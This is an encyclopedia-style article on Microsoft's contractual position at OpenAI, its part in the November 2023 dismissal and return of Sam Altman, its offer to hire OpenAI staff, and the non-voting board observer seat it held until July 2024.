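# Microsoft's role in the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and its observer seat on OpenAI's board

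## What Microsoft could and could not do at OpenAI before November 2023

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the GPT language models and ChatGPT. Microsoft was its largest investor but had no seat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled it. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the job within five days. During the crisis Microsoft offered to employ Altman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him. Afterwards it held a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

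Microsoft's power before the crisis rested on contracts that are still partly confidential. The fullest public account of them is *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA read the agreements and internal documents from both companies, then removed commercially sensitive passages before publication. Much of the other public information comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, filed in 2024 against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft. Musk's claims failed in May 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026), but the case made many private emails and messages public. These need some care, because the latest batch was a partial record selected to support Musk's case, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that went through more than 200 of the documents.

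### A nonprofit board in charge of a company

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. By 2017 they were worried that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people at most intellectual work, would cost more than donors would give. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed facts of what came next in her January 2026 ruling in the Musk case (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and the nonprofit then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it.

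The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Around the start of 2023, a new entity called OpenAI Global, LLC replaced the original partnership as the vehicle for investors' money. OpenAI (2025), in a court filing, dated the new entity to 28 December 2022.

The CMA found that under the 2023 investors' agreement, a manager company called OpenAI GP LLC still controlled strategy, management and daily operations. The nonprofit owned that company outright, so the nonprofit's directors, rather than the investors who had paid for most of the business, decided who ran it.

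At the start of November 2023 there were six directors. Three were OpenAI executives:

- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, president
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist

The other three were independent of the company:

- Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, a researcher on AI and security policy

None of them sat there for an investor. OpenAI's charter gave the directors the job of representing the interests of "humanity", as described in The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. They also decided whether and when OpenAI had reached AGI. That mattered a good deal to Microsoft, because its licence covered only technology short of AGI, and a declaration by the board would have cut it off from later models. (At the 2026 trial Musk's lawyer described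 the 2023 agreement as extending to AGI. The CMA, which had read the agreement, found that OpenAI kept exclusive rights over AGI, and its reading is the safer one.)

### Thirteen billion dollars

Microsoft supplied OpenAI with discounted computing from 2016, but by early 2018 its executives were losing interest. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips used to train AI systems). A year later, after looking closely at Google's lead in training large models, Scott told colleagues it had made him "very, very worried". Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, still wanted the company to build its own AI. According to the deposition that GeekWire read, chief executive Satya Nadella and Scott drove the decision to back OpenAI instead.

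Three investments followed. The ceilings below come from the ruling on FindLaw; the multiples are simple division.

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Ceiling on its return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | up to $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The CMA removed the value of Microsoft's 2021 deal with OpenAI from its published decision. The ruling puts it at $2 billion, while GeekWire reports "up to" $2 billion. Neither company disclosed the deal until January 2023.

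Added together, the initial ceilings come to $92 billion. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected the same return in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's directors, which GeekWire reported from the trial. A cap that high did not restrain Microsoft much. At the outset, in July 2019, its finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected the main financial gain to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business. As OpenAI's supplier as well as its investor, Microsoft stood to gain from Azure sales even if its investment never paid out.

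### Director, observer, investor

Fortune (2023) pointed out when the crisis broke that large investors usually get some say in how a company is run, through governance rights or board seats. Their position determines what kind of say they get.

- A director votes. On OpenAI's nonprofit board, that included voting to appoint or dismiss the chief executive. A director's duty is to the organisation, even when an outside investor chose that director.
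- A board observer may attend meetings and see confidential board material but has no vote. An observer can hear of a plan early and argue against it, and the directors can go ahead anyway.
- An investor with veto rights may never enter the boardroom. Certain decisions, usually ones that threaten the value of the investment, need the investor's consent. The investor can refuse, but cannot put a plan of its own in place.

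Before November 2023 Microsoft was only an investor with veto rights. The observer role came afterwards, Fortune (2024) reported, within weeks of Altman's dismissal.

According to a footnote in the CMA decision, the 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit. Microsoft never used that right. The 2023 agreements, which brought in ten times as much money as the first deal, did not include it, so Microsoft could not appoint a director when the crisis began. The CMA gave no reason for the change.

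Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had been a personal link between the two boards. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, according to Bloomberg's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026), and also sat on OpenAI's board for a time, but left the latter before November 2023. He was not Microsoft's nominee, since Microsoft never exercised its right of appointment.

A Microsoft director's vote alone could not have blocked Altman's dismissal. Four of the six directors agreed to it, and four would still have been a majority of seven. Nor would a seat have guaranteed Microsoft a warning, since the four made the decision without Altman and Brockman, the other two directors. A Microsoft appointee might have heard the directors' worries about Altman in the preceding months, but that is a guess.

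### The veto over "Major Decisions"

Microsoft's veto dated from its first investment. GeekWire found it described in an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which listed approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, distributions of money to the partners, and any merger or dissolution.

Microsoft could block any major decision on the list because it had contributed most of the money. Such a decision needed approval from a majority of the limited partners (investors who put in money but do not manage the business), with votes weighted by contribution. Microsoft's $1 billion was about 85% of the total, which implies that the other investors put in roughly $180 million. Even voting together, they could not block a decision that Microsoft approved.

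OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its for-profit arm in 2025. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the change. He also testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" and no role on the board. Microsoft had no part in governing OpenAI, but it could block a few large changes.

Microsoft's veto did not cover the choice of chief executive. Microsoft held it as an investor in the for-profit company, and it applied to proposals that required the partners' approval. The directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company could dismiss Altman without that approval, and Microsoft had no membership interest or vote in the nonprofit. The CMA found that investors' votes under the 2023 agreement still covered only matters related to "typical financial investor protections". Fortune (2025) also reported that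 OpenAI's investors had no vote on management decisions.

The CMA's published text mentions a further Microsoft right under the 2023 agreement but redacts its description. Nothing public suggests that it concerned the chief executive, and Microsoft did not invoke any such right when the board acted. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella complained at trial that a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". He was objecting to how the board had treated a partner and did not point to a clause it had broken.

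### Who needed whom

In ordinary business, Microsoft influenced OpenAI more through the computing power it supplied than through its veto. Training a large model takes many specialised chips networked together in a data centre, and from 2019 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. The later agreements required OpenAI to buy the supercomputers Microsoft built for it and to host all its models and services on Azure. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could use its control of this supply to put significant pressure on OpenAI. Its examples are heavily redacted, but one passage shows that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

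OpenAI also needed more money from Microsoft. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that the goal people cited most inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach that figure to justify an investment of up to $10 billion. GeekWire reported that OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response.

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it could have closer access to management than the directors did. Toner and McCauley, both voting directors, learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Two months later, Altman texted Nadella to ask whether he had a preference on when to start charging for it. Nadella answered that sooner was best, and the paid version went on sale on 1 February 2023. Altman already hoped to launch it by the end of January, so Nadella's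 answer may not have affected the timing.

OpenAI did not always do what suited Microsoft. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for businesses that competed for Microsoft's corporate customers. Microsoft cited the launch to the CMA as evidence of OpenAI's independence. Microsoft stood to benefit from that argument, but OpenAI was in fact competing for its customers.

Microsoft depended on OpenAI too, and Nadella had worried about this well before the crisis. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared the $10 billion investment, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft to supply the operating system for its personal computer in 1981. Microsoft later licensed that software to IBM's competitors and eventually outgrew IBM.

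Nadella explained the risk when Musk's lawyer produced the email at trial. He called the investment a "one-way door", GeekWire reported. Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without scarce computing power. Nadella said Microsoft was leaving much of the work on its most important technology to OpenAI, which he called "a massive dependency". By 2023 Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine and was adding AI features to Windows and its office software.

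Microsoft's protection against this was access to the technology. It held a broad licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the 2023 agreement let it place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI over the first three years. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged this would make one in ten engineers there a Microsoft employee. *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026) reports his testimony that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property but not control of the company. Nadella was speaking for a defendant, and notes of an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives contain the phrase "we are effectively owning", apparently about OpenAI. But the agreements support his testimony that Microsoft had no formal control of OpenAI.

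The licence protected Microsoft against only part of the risk. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have its stake in the technology if OpenAI collapsed. Microsoft had no such protection for new models, because OpenAI decided which ones to develop and its researchers did the work. Microsoft had no contractual way to keep those researchers at OpenAI if the board's decisions drove them out.

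## The firing and Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff, 17 to 21 November 2023

The four directors who dismissed Altman did not consult Microsoft first. On Thursday 16 November, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended his employment and named Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, according to Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told Murati that evening, and she promised to keep quiet. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had kept the directors' discussions from Altman because, if Altman had known of them, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Nadella worked closely with Altman, so a warning to Microsoft might also have reached Altman.

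### Friday: a few minutes' warning

Microsoft heard the news from Murati rather than from a director. Nadella testified that someone pulled him out of a meeting to tell him, The Wealth Advisor reports. Accounts of how much warning he had differ:

- Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, which it did at noon Pacific time, according to GeekWire.
- Another account puts the call at about 11:30, with the announcement due within 20 minutes.
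- The CMA found that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. Elsewhere in the same decision it described the board as acting "without prior notice to Microsoft".

A call between 11:30 and 11:50 roughly fits all these timings, because OpenAI published its announcement as soon as the board had told Altman. The directors had signed the decision the day before without telling Microsoft, which got only minutes' notice of the announcement.

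Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that "Mira sounded like she had been run over by a truck." Nadella called D'Angelo, who repeated OpenAI's announced reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. D'Angelo told him there had been no impropriety but would not say more.

Microsoft's executives then held a video call and outlined three plans, according to a person close to the conversation. The first was to support Murati and try to learn why the board had acted. The second, if the directors would neither explain the decision nor reverse it, was to use Microsoft's leverage, including billions of dollars it had pledged to OpenAI but not yet paid, to get Altman reappointed and directors replaced. The third was to hire Altman and his most talented colleagues and rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft.

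Nadella's public statement that Friday followed the first plan. He wrote that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need" and remained committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team". He did not mention Altman. Microsoft later collected his statements from the crisis in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023).

### Saturday: a new company on paper

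The first plan did not last long. Brockman resigned within hours of the dismissal, as did OpenAI's head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and several other researchers. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

At 7:42 on Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman to ask if he was free to talk. Altman was on a call with the board. "Call when done," Nadella replied. "I have one idea."

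At 8:25 that evening Nadella sent Altman a detailed message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and could file the papers when the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft would then put money into the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman answered "kk".

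Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft had established the subsidiary by the morning after the dismissal. Smith's message, however, shows that by Saturday evening the legal work was complete but nobody had registered the company.

Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, a figure Nadella confirmed in his deposition. The estimate covered matching employees' pay and their unvested equity, the promised stakes in OpenAI that they would give up by leaving early. It was nearly twice Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI.

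Reports differ on the amount. Gulf News attributes the $25 billion estimate to one of OpenAI's co-founders. In *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, Atkins (2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at trial offering up to $29 billion. The $25 billion may be an estimate and the $29 billion an upper limit. Nadella's deposition is the better source for treating $25 billion as Microsoft's own calculation.

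Microsoft would have gained OpenAI's researchers for that money and owned whatever they built next, including AGI. But a mass transfer could have brought lawsuits and government intervention. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the researchers was "definitely not my preferred thing".

### Sunday: the talks fail

Over the weekend Altman and the directors discussed his return. Field describes 78 texts between Altman and Murati over 14 hours, starting early on Sunday evening. Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration". Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it "doesn't work" and that they needed to start preparing for "plan b".

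Later Altman asked Murati how the directors were leaning, adding that "satya and others" were anxious. She replied, "Directionally very bad." The directors wanted a new chief executive that night and had chosen Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, rather than Murati. She wrote that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this".

Field puts this exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning. That cannot be Pacific time, because Nadella had already named Shear publicly in his second statement on X, which the CMA times at 11:53 p.m. Pacific on Sunday.

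In that statement Nadella said he looked forward to getting to know Shear and OpenAI's new leadership. He then announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new advanced AI research team, and said Microsoft would move quickly to give them the resources they needed.

Murati, whom Nadella had promised to support, was no longer in charge of OpenAI. Nadella also no longer wrote, as he had on Friday, that the agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft everything it needed. He expressed confidence in Microsoft's own product plans and ability to innovate, and he had a second source of research in Altman's team. He still promised to work with OpenAI while recruiting Altman, whom its board had just dismissed.

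### Did Microsoft hire Altman and Brockman?

Many reports treated the hiring as done. On Monday, Fortune (2023) called the two men Microsoft's "newest employees". Altman did nothing to discourage this, replying to Nadella's announcement with "the mission continues". The CMA wrote that Microsoft supported Altman "by temporarily hiring him".

Nadella wrote that Altman and his colleagues "will be joining" Microsoft, and Altman wrote two days later that he had "decided to join msft on sun evening". Both phrases describe an agreement to start work. When Nadella made the announcement, Microsoft could not yet have registered the subsidiary meant to employ them. None of these accounts mentions a signed contract, a start date or any pay.

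Altman and Brockman probably accepted an offer from Microsoft but never became employees. The CMA's wording leaves some doubt, but the CMA was summarising Microsoft's support for Altman and did not examine his employment status. People also used "hired" loosely that weekend. In their texts, Altman and Murati said she had already rehired him at OpenAI, although he had not got his job back.

### Monday: the staff letter

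On Monday 20 November OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board, threatening to resign and "join the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary" unless all the directors stepped down and Altman and Brockman returned. Within days more than 750 people had signed, nearly the whole company. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed.

Murati told Scott about Sutskever's signature early that morning and said they were close to getting the board to resign. "For real this time?" he asked. She also asked Nadella for a public statement of support for OpenAI's staff, saying it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon". She meant Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk, who had started the AI company xAI.

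Scott publicly answered the staff at 6:31 a.m. Pacific on Tuesday. He wrote on X that Microsoft had seen the petition and that, if needed, everyone at OpenAI had "a role at Microsoft that matches your compensation". This went further than Nadella's statement on Sunday, which had mentioned only Altman, Brockman and unnamed colleagues.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign much easier to carry out. An employee who resigned on principle would normally lose salary and unvested equity and have to look for work. OpenAI's employees could instead keep their colleagues and chief executive and expect similar pay. The $25 billion estimate works out at about $33 million for each of 750 people, although individual holdings would have varied widely.

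The offer also meant that if the staff left, much of the team could continue the same research under Altman at Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit board had no authority. Otherwise, they might have scattered among several companies. Murati had told Altman on the Sunday night that sending the letter "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit and did not want his "hand on agi". But if the staff followed him to Microsoft, the directors would lose OpenAI's workforce without stopping Altman from building advanced AI.

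### What the directors thought of the offer

Toner confirmed much of this at the 2026 trial. Luciano-Adams reports her testimony that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Toner said the offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threat to leave and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Her testimony is the best evidence of the offer's effect, because she was one of the board members it put under pressure. She had no obvious reason to overstate Microsoft's part, though her account makes the board's retreat look less like a change of mind about Altman.

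The directors had not expected to need an answer to any of this. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not thought the employees would "feel strongly either way". The directors had also counted on Murati. Toner complained that Murati did not tell her own team how much her concerns about Altman had contributed to the decision to fire him. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati testified that the board's process could not be trusted and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's live blog of the trial.

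The directors' case against Altman did not concern Microsoft. Toner described a pattern of behaviour, including problems with "honesty and candor", rather than one decisive act. Sutskever had set out the complaints in a 52-page memo, with screenshots mostly from Murati, and accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". McCauley testified by video that employees had begun to copy Altman's behaviour, producing "a culture of deceit", according to Field and Lopatto on the live blog.

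The board told Microsoft almost none of this. Toner testified that the directors took no input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer before they acted. Afterwards they felt bound by confidentiality and were overwhelmed by the public reaction. The CMA found only a very limited number of direct contacts, all between one Microsoft executive and one director. Murati's testimony that Nadella met with the board may refer to some of those contacts or to wider contact.

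Microsoft therefore had to work out the reasons for itself. Early on the Sunday, Scott emailed Nadella, Smith and other executives that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Nadella still suspected "jealousy" when he testified in 2026. The directors believed they could no longer supervise their chief executive, but because they stayed silent, Microsoft could easily see the firing as the result of a personal quarrel.

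Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, whose leaders would have taken over. He opposed it, and the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

Sutskever and Toner also disagreed about how bad OpenAI's collapse would be. Sutskever recalled the company's executives warning the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, which he did not accept in the circumstances. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, he told the court that he had changed his position because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called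 the change "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt.

### Nadella's reasons

One of several reasons Nadella gave for his actions was that customers had bought Microsoft products that ran on OpenAI's models and wanted to know whether the products would keep working. During the crisis, he told the journalist Kara Swisher in a podcast interview that Microsoft was "below them [OpenAI], above them, around them".

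At trial Musk's lawyer presented this as a boast about control. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director called by Musk's side, testified that she had found it "terrifying" for the same reason. Nadella said he was describing technology: computing power below OpenAI's models, sales of access around them, and Microsoft's own products above. He said he had wanted to reassure people that all of this would continue even if OpenAI did not survive. His explanation fits the question he was answering, but the quotation also shows how confident he was that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI as an organisation.

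Nadella was more worried about losing the people. In his deposition, he said the worst outcome would have been for them to leave and "go to our competition". He told the jury that he did not want recruiters to pick off employees, or Altman and Brockman to start a competing company. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News. Murati's text about Hassabis and Musk shows that OpenAI's management had the same fear at the time, so Nadella did not invent this reason for the trial.

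His third explanation is harder to accept. He called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he had wanted to help the directors "get control of their own employees". But the job offer weakened the directors' control by giving employees somewhere to go, and Scott repeated the offer publicly after the employees had threatened to take it.

Atkins reports that Nadella also denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. That may be literally true, since Microsoft dealt mostly with Altman and OpenAI's executives. But the second of Microsoft's three plans was to get Altman reappointed. Altman also wrote in his text to Murati that Nadella had joined him in rejecting a compromise that D'Angelo was trying to arrange. The text is Altman's summary of a conversation, so it does not establish exactly what Nadella said, but it suggests that Nadella took a side in the negotiations,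 even if he never demanded Altman's return.

### Tuesday: an agreement in principle

By Tuesday 21 November the directors were negotiating the terms of Altman's return. He kept Nadella, Scott and Smith informed during the day and discussed possible new directors with them. At 10:03 p.m. Pacific OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to come back as chief executive, with a largely new board.

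Microsoft updated its blog at 10:15. Nadella welcomed the changes to the board as a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". Altman wrote that when he decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft, it was clearly the best path for him and the team. He added that, with the new board and Nadella's support, he was looking forward to returning to OpenAI.

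## The new board and the observer seat, November 2023 to July 2024

After Altman returned, OpenAI's nonprofit had three directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to stay on from the old board. Microsoft got no vote on the new board, but its executives had texted Altman on 21 November about which candidates they liked and disliked. On 29 November, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have an observer on the board.

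### Whom Microsoft wanted, and whom it opposed

The thread began with Altman, Nadella and Kevin Scott, and Nadella later added Brad Smith. The first public version hid the names of the unsuccessful candidates. GeekWire reported that many of those names became public in May 2026, when lawyers introduced a less redacted version during Nadella's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*.

On the Tuesday morning Altman wrote that he had "a positive update, ish". Later he said things looked "reasonably positive" for a five-member board. Nadella asked whether a board including Summers was "still the plan", so he had evidently heard of the idea before. Altman replied that Summers was confirmed and the other places were "still up in air", according to GeekWire's account of the redacted thread.

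Altman then asked whether another candidate would "be ok with you", and Nadella answered "No". The candidate was probably Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google Cloud, whom Scott opposed with a "strong no" and then a "Strong strong no". Nadella testified that he had expected "conflicts because of our major competition with Google", according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft-OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*.

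Nadella opposed Bing Gordon for a similar reason. Scott had suggested Gordon, a video-game executive and venture capitalist, until Nadella pointed out his links to Amazon. Gordon had spent 14 years on Amazon's board and kept ties to the company after stepping down.

Microsoft had an understandable reason for both objections, since a director would see confidential plans on which its products depended. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for its computing power, so the nonprofit might have benefited from a director who knew another large cloud company.

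These were the other candidates who drew a comment in the thread or came from Nadella or Smith:

| Candidate | Background | Suggested by | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | None reported |
| Ursula Burns | Former chief executive of Xerox | Nadella | None reported |
| Anne Sweeney | Former president of Disney-ABC Television Group | Smith | "solid, thoughtful, calm" (Smith) |
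| Leslie Kilgore | Former marketing chief of Netflix | Smith | "Very reasonable" (Scott) |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Not reported | "great" (Scott); Nadella liked the message |

Scott also listed Amy Rao, co-chair of Human Rights Watch, and five current or former company executives: Emilie Choi of Coinbase, Julia Hartz of Eventbrite, Ciporra Herman of Facebook, Maynard Webb of LiveOps and Jeff Weiner of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He then offered to leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, adding that he was "not really serious", and Nadella gave the offer a thumbs down.

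### The board that resulted

Altman eventually proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Taylor would handle the investigation into his dismissal.

Smith warned Altman that choosing Summers was too risky. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he said, calling Summers smart "but so mercurial." Altman wrote of the arrangement, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number. GeekWire does not report whether Nadella and Summers spoke.

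(GeekWire places this exchange in the evening, but it also times a later message, in which Altman thanked the group for its "partnership and trust", at 2:38 p.m. They may have settled the matter by mid-afternoon.)

OpenAI announced Altman's three names that night. Summers got some say over Altman's future, as Smith had feared. He and Taylor made up the committee that oversaw the review of the crisis. By 8 December they had hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review, according to an update Taylor added to his and Altman's messages to staff. Altman kept his job and rejoined the board in March 2024.

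Microsoft got little of what it asked for. The American Bazaar, a news site for the Indian-American community, reports that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates and none joined the initial board. GeekWire's list contains 11 people whom Microsoft's executives clearly suggested in earnest, or 13 counting Johnson and Scott himself. Of those, only Desmond-Hellmann later became a director, as one of three new independent members announced in March 2024. Nadella's suggestion may have helped her, but her appointment came nearly four months later, and the public evidence does not show why the board chose her.

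The objections also had mixed results. Greene and Gordon stayed off the board, but Summers joined it despite Smith's warning and served until November 2025.

### Did Microsoft have a veto over directors?

Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters during the trial that Microsoft had been "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". GeekWire described the texts as closer to "a shadow veto", and Luciano-Adams wrote that Nadella had "vetoed" candidates.

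GeekWire reported that Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions by asking for his views, and that the board could have ignored those views. Asked what Microsoft could do if the board ignored them, he answered "None", according to The American Bazaar. Taylor supported him on the formal point, testifying that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one.

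Nadella was right that Microsoft had no legal power over these appointments, since its veto over "Major Decisions" did not cover the nonprofit's directors. Summers's appointment also shows that Altman was willing to go ahead despite the doubts of Microsoft's president.

But the directors could ignore Nadella's objection to a candidate only if they had a chance to consider that candidate. Altman was consulting Microsoft while he negotiated the board's membership, and if he dropped Greene because Nadella said no, the directors may never have discussed her. Altman also had a strong reason to keep Microsoft happy, because its standing offer to hire OpenAI's staff gave him much of his bargaining power. Nobody has shown that he dropped Greene for this reason, but he asked whether she would be "ok", which suggests that Nadella's answer mattered to him.

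The CMA found that Microsoft was consulted only indirectly, through Altman, and that its role was "not decisive". It redacted the passage that follows, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. It also placed the consultation after the board had agreed in principle to Altman's return, but the texts suggest it began while the outcome was still uncertain. Still, the CMA's finding fits the result better than Toberoff's charge. Microsoft probably had enough influence to keep a particular person out, but it could not choose the board.

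### Why no safety experts?

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a safety background. Nadella said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

That was a reasonable reading of the previous four days. The old directors had dismissed Altman over doubts about his honesty rather than a particular safety failure, and they had badly misjudged how the staff would react. It was a much weaker answer to the question of who should govern OpenAI. The nonprofit's directors had to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and they were about to lose Helen Toner, who studied AI and security policy. Neither of the new directors, Taylor and Summers, specialized in AI safety.

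Taylor promised on 29 November to build a larger board with expertise "from technology to safety to policy". Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, joined the board in August 2024, after Microsoft had given up its observer seat. He now chairs the board's safety committee, according to Courthouse News.

### What the observer could see and do

Nadella had publicly called for changes to OpenAI's governance during the crisis and said in interviews that Microsoft did not want more surprises. The day after the agreement, Fortune (2023) predicted that Microsoft would get "much more of a foothold" in OpenAI's decisions.

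On 29 November, when the new board formally took over, Altman and Taylor each told staff that the board would include a non-voting observer for Microsoft. In the same message, Altman thanked Microsoft's leaders, writing that they "were ready to welcome all of us" if he had failed to return. According to the CMA, Microsoft gained the right to appoint an observer in December.

Microsoft's representative had an observer's usual access to meetings and confidential information but could not vote, even on the choice of directors, according to *Microsoft to take non-voting, observer position* (2023), a news report on the announcement.

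OpenAI's announcement did not specify which papers the observer would receive, or whether the directors could ask the observer to leave when they discussed Microsoft. Companies often exclude observers from discussions in which the observer's employer has a conflict of interest. Microsoft had many such conflicts, because it sold computing power to OpenAI and competed with it for business customers. An observer also could not prevent another surprise if the directors made a decision among themselves, as they had in November.

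Accounts differ on how much Microsoft wanted the seat. Nadella had said publicly that Microsoft did not want a board seat, but Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* reports that Microsoft "pushed for the spot". Both can be true if Nadella meant a voting seat. Smith told reporters in late November that the governance changes "are giving us more confidence".

### Dee Templeton

Microsoft gave the observer role to Deannah "Dee" Templeton, its vice president for technology and research partnerships and operations. On 5 January 2024, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Picks Dee Templeton as OpenAI Board Observer* (2024) reported the appointment, citing an anonymous source who said she had already begun attending meetings. Both companies declined to comment.

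Templeton had joined Microsoft in 1998 as the first woman in a technical job at its New Zealand office. By 2024 she reported to Microsoft's chief technology officer and led a team that managed technical partnerships, including the one with OpenAI. She therefore knew the working relationship in detail, but she also received confidential information about a company whose dealings with Microsoft were part of her job.

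There is very little public evidence of what she did as observer. GeekWire, Courthouse News and Luciano-Adams covered Nadella's testimony about the new board but reported nothing about her work on it. Microsoft later wrote that the position had provided "insights into the board's activities without compromising its independence", but gave no examples.

OpenAI's board grew from three directors to eight while Microsoft held the observer seat. Altman and three independent directors joined in March 2024, followed in June by Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had led the National Security Agency. In June, OpenAI also announced a major partnership with Apple, a Microsoft competitor. If the board discussed the deal beforehand, Templeton may have heard about it, but there is no public record of whether she was present.

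### The resignation letter

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on 9 July 2024, "effective immediately", in a letter from Keith Dolliver, one of its lawyers. The letter's wording confirmed a decision already made, so Axios, which saw the letter, inferred that the companies had discussed the move beforehand.

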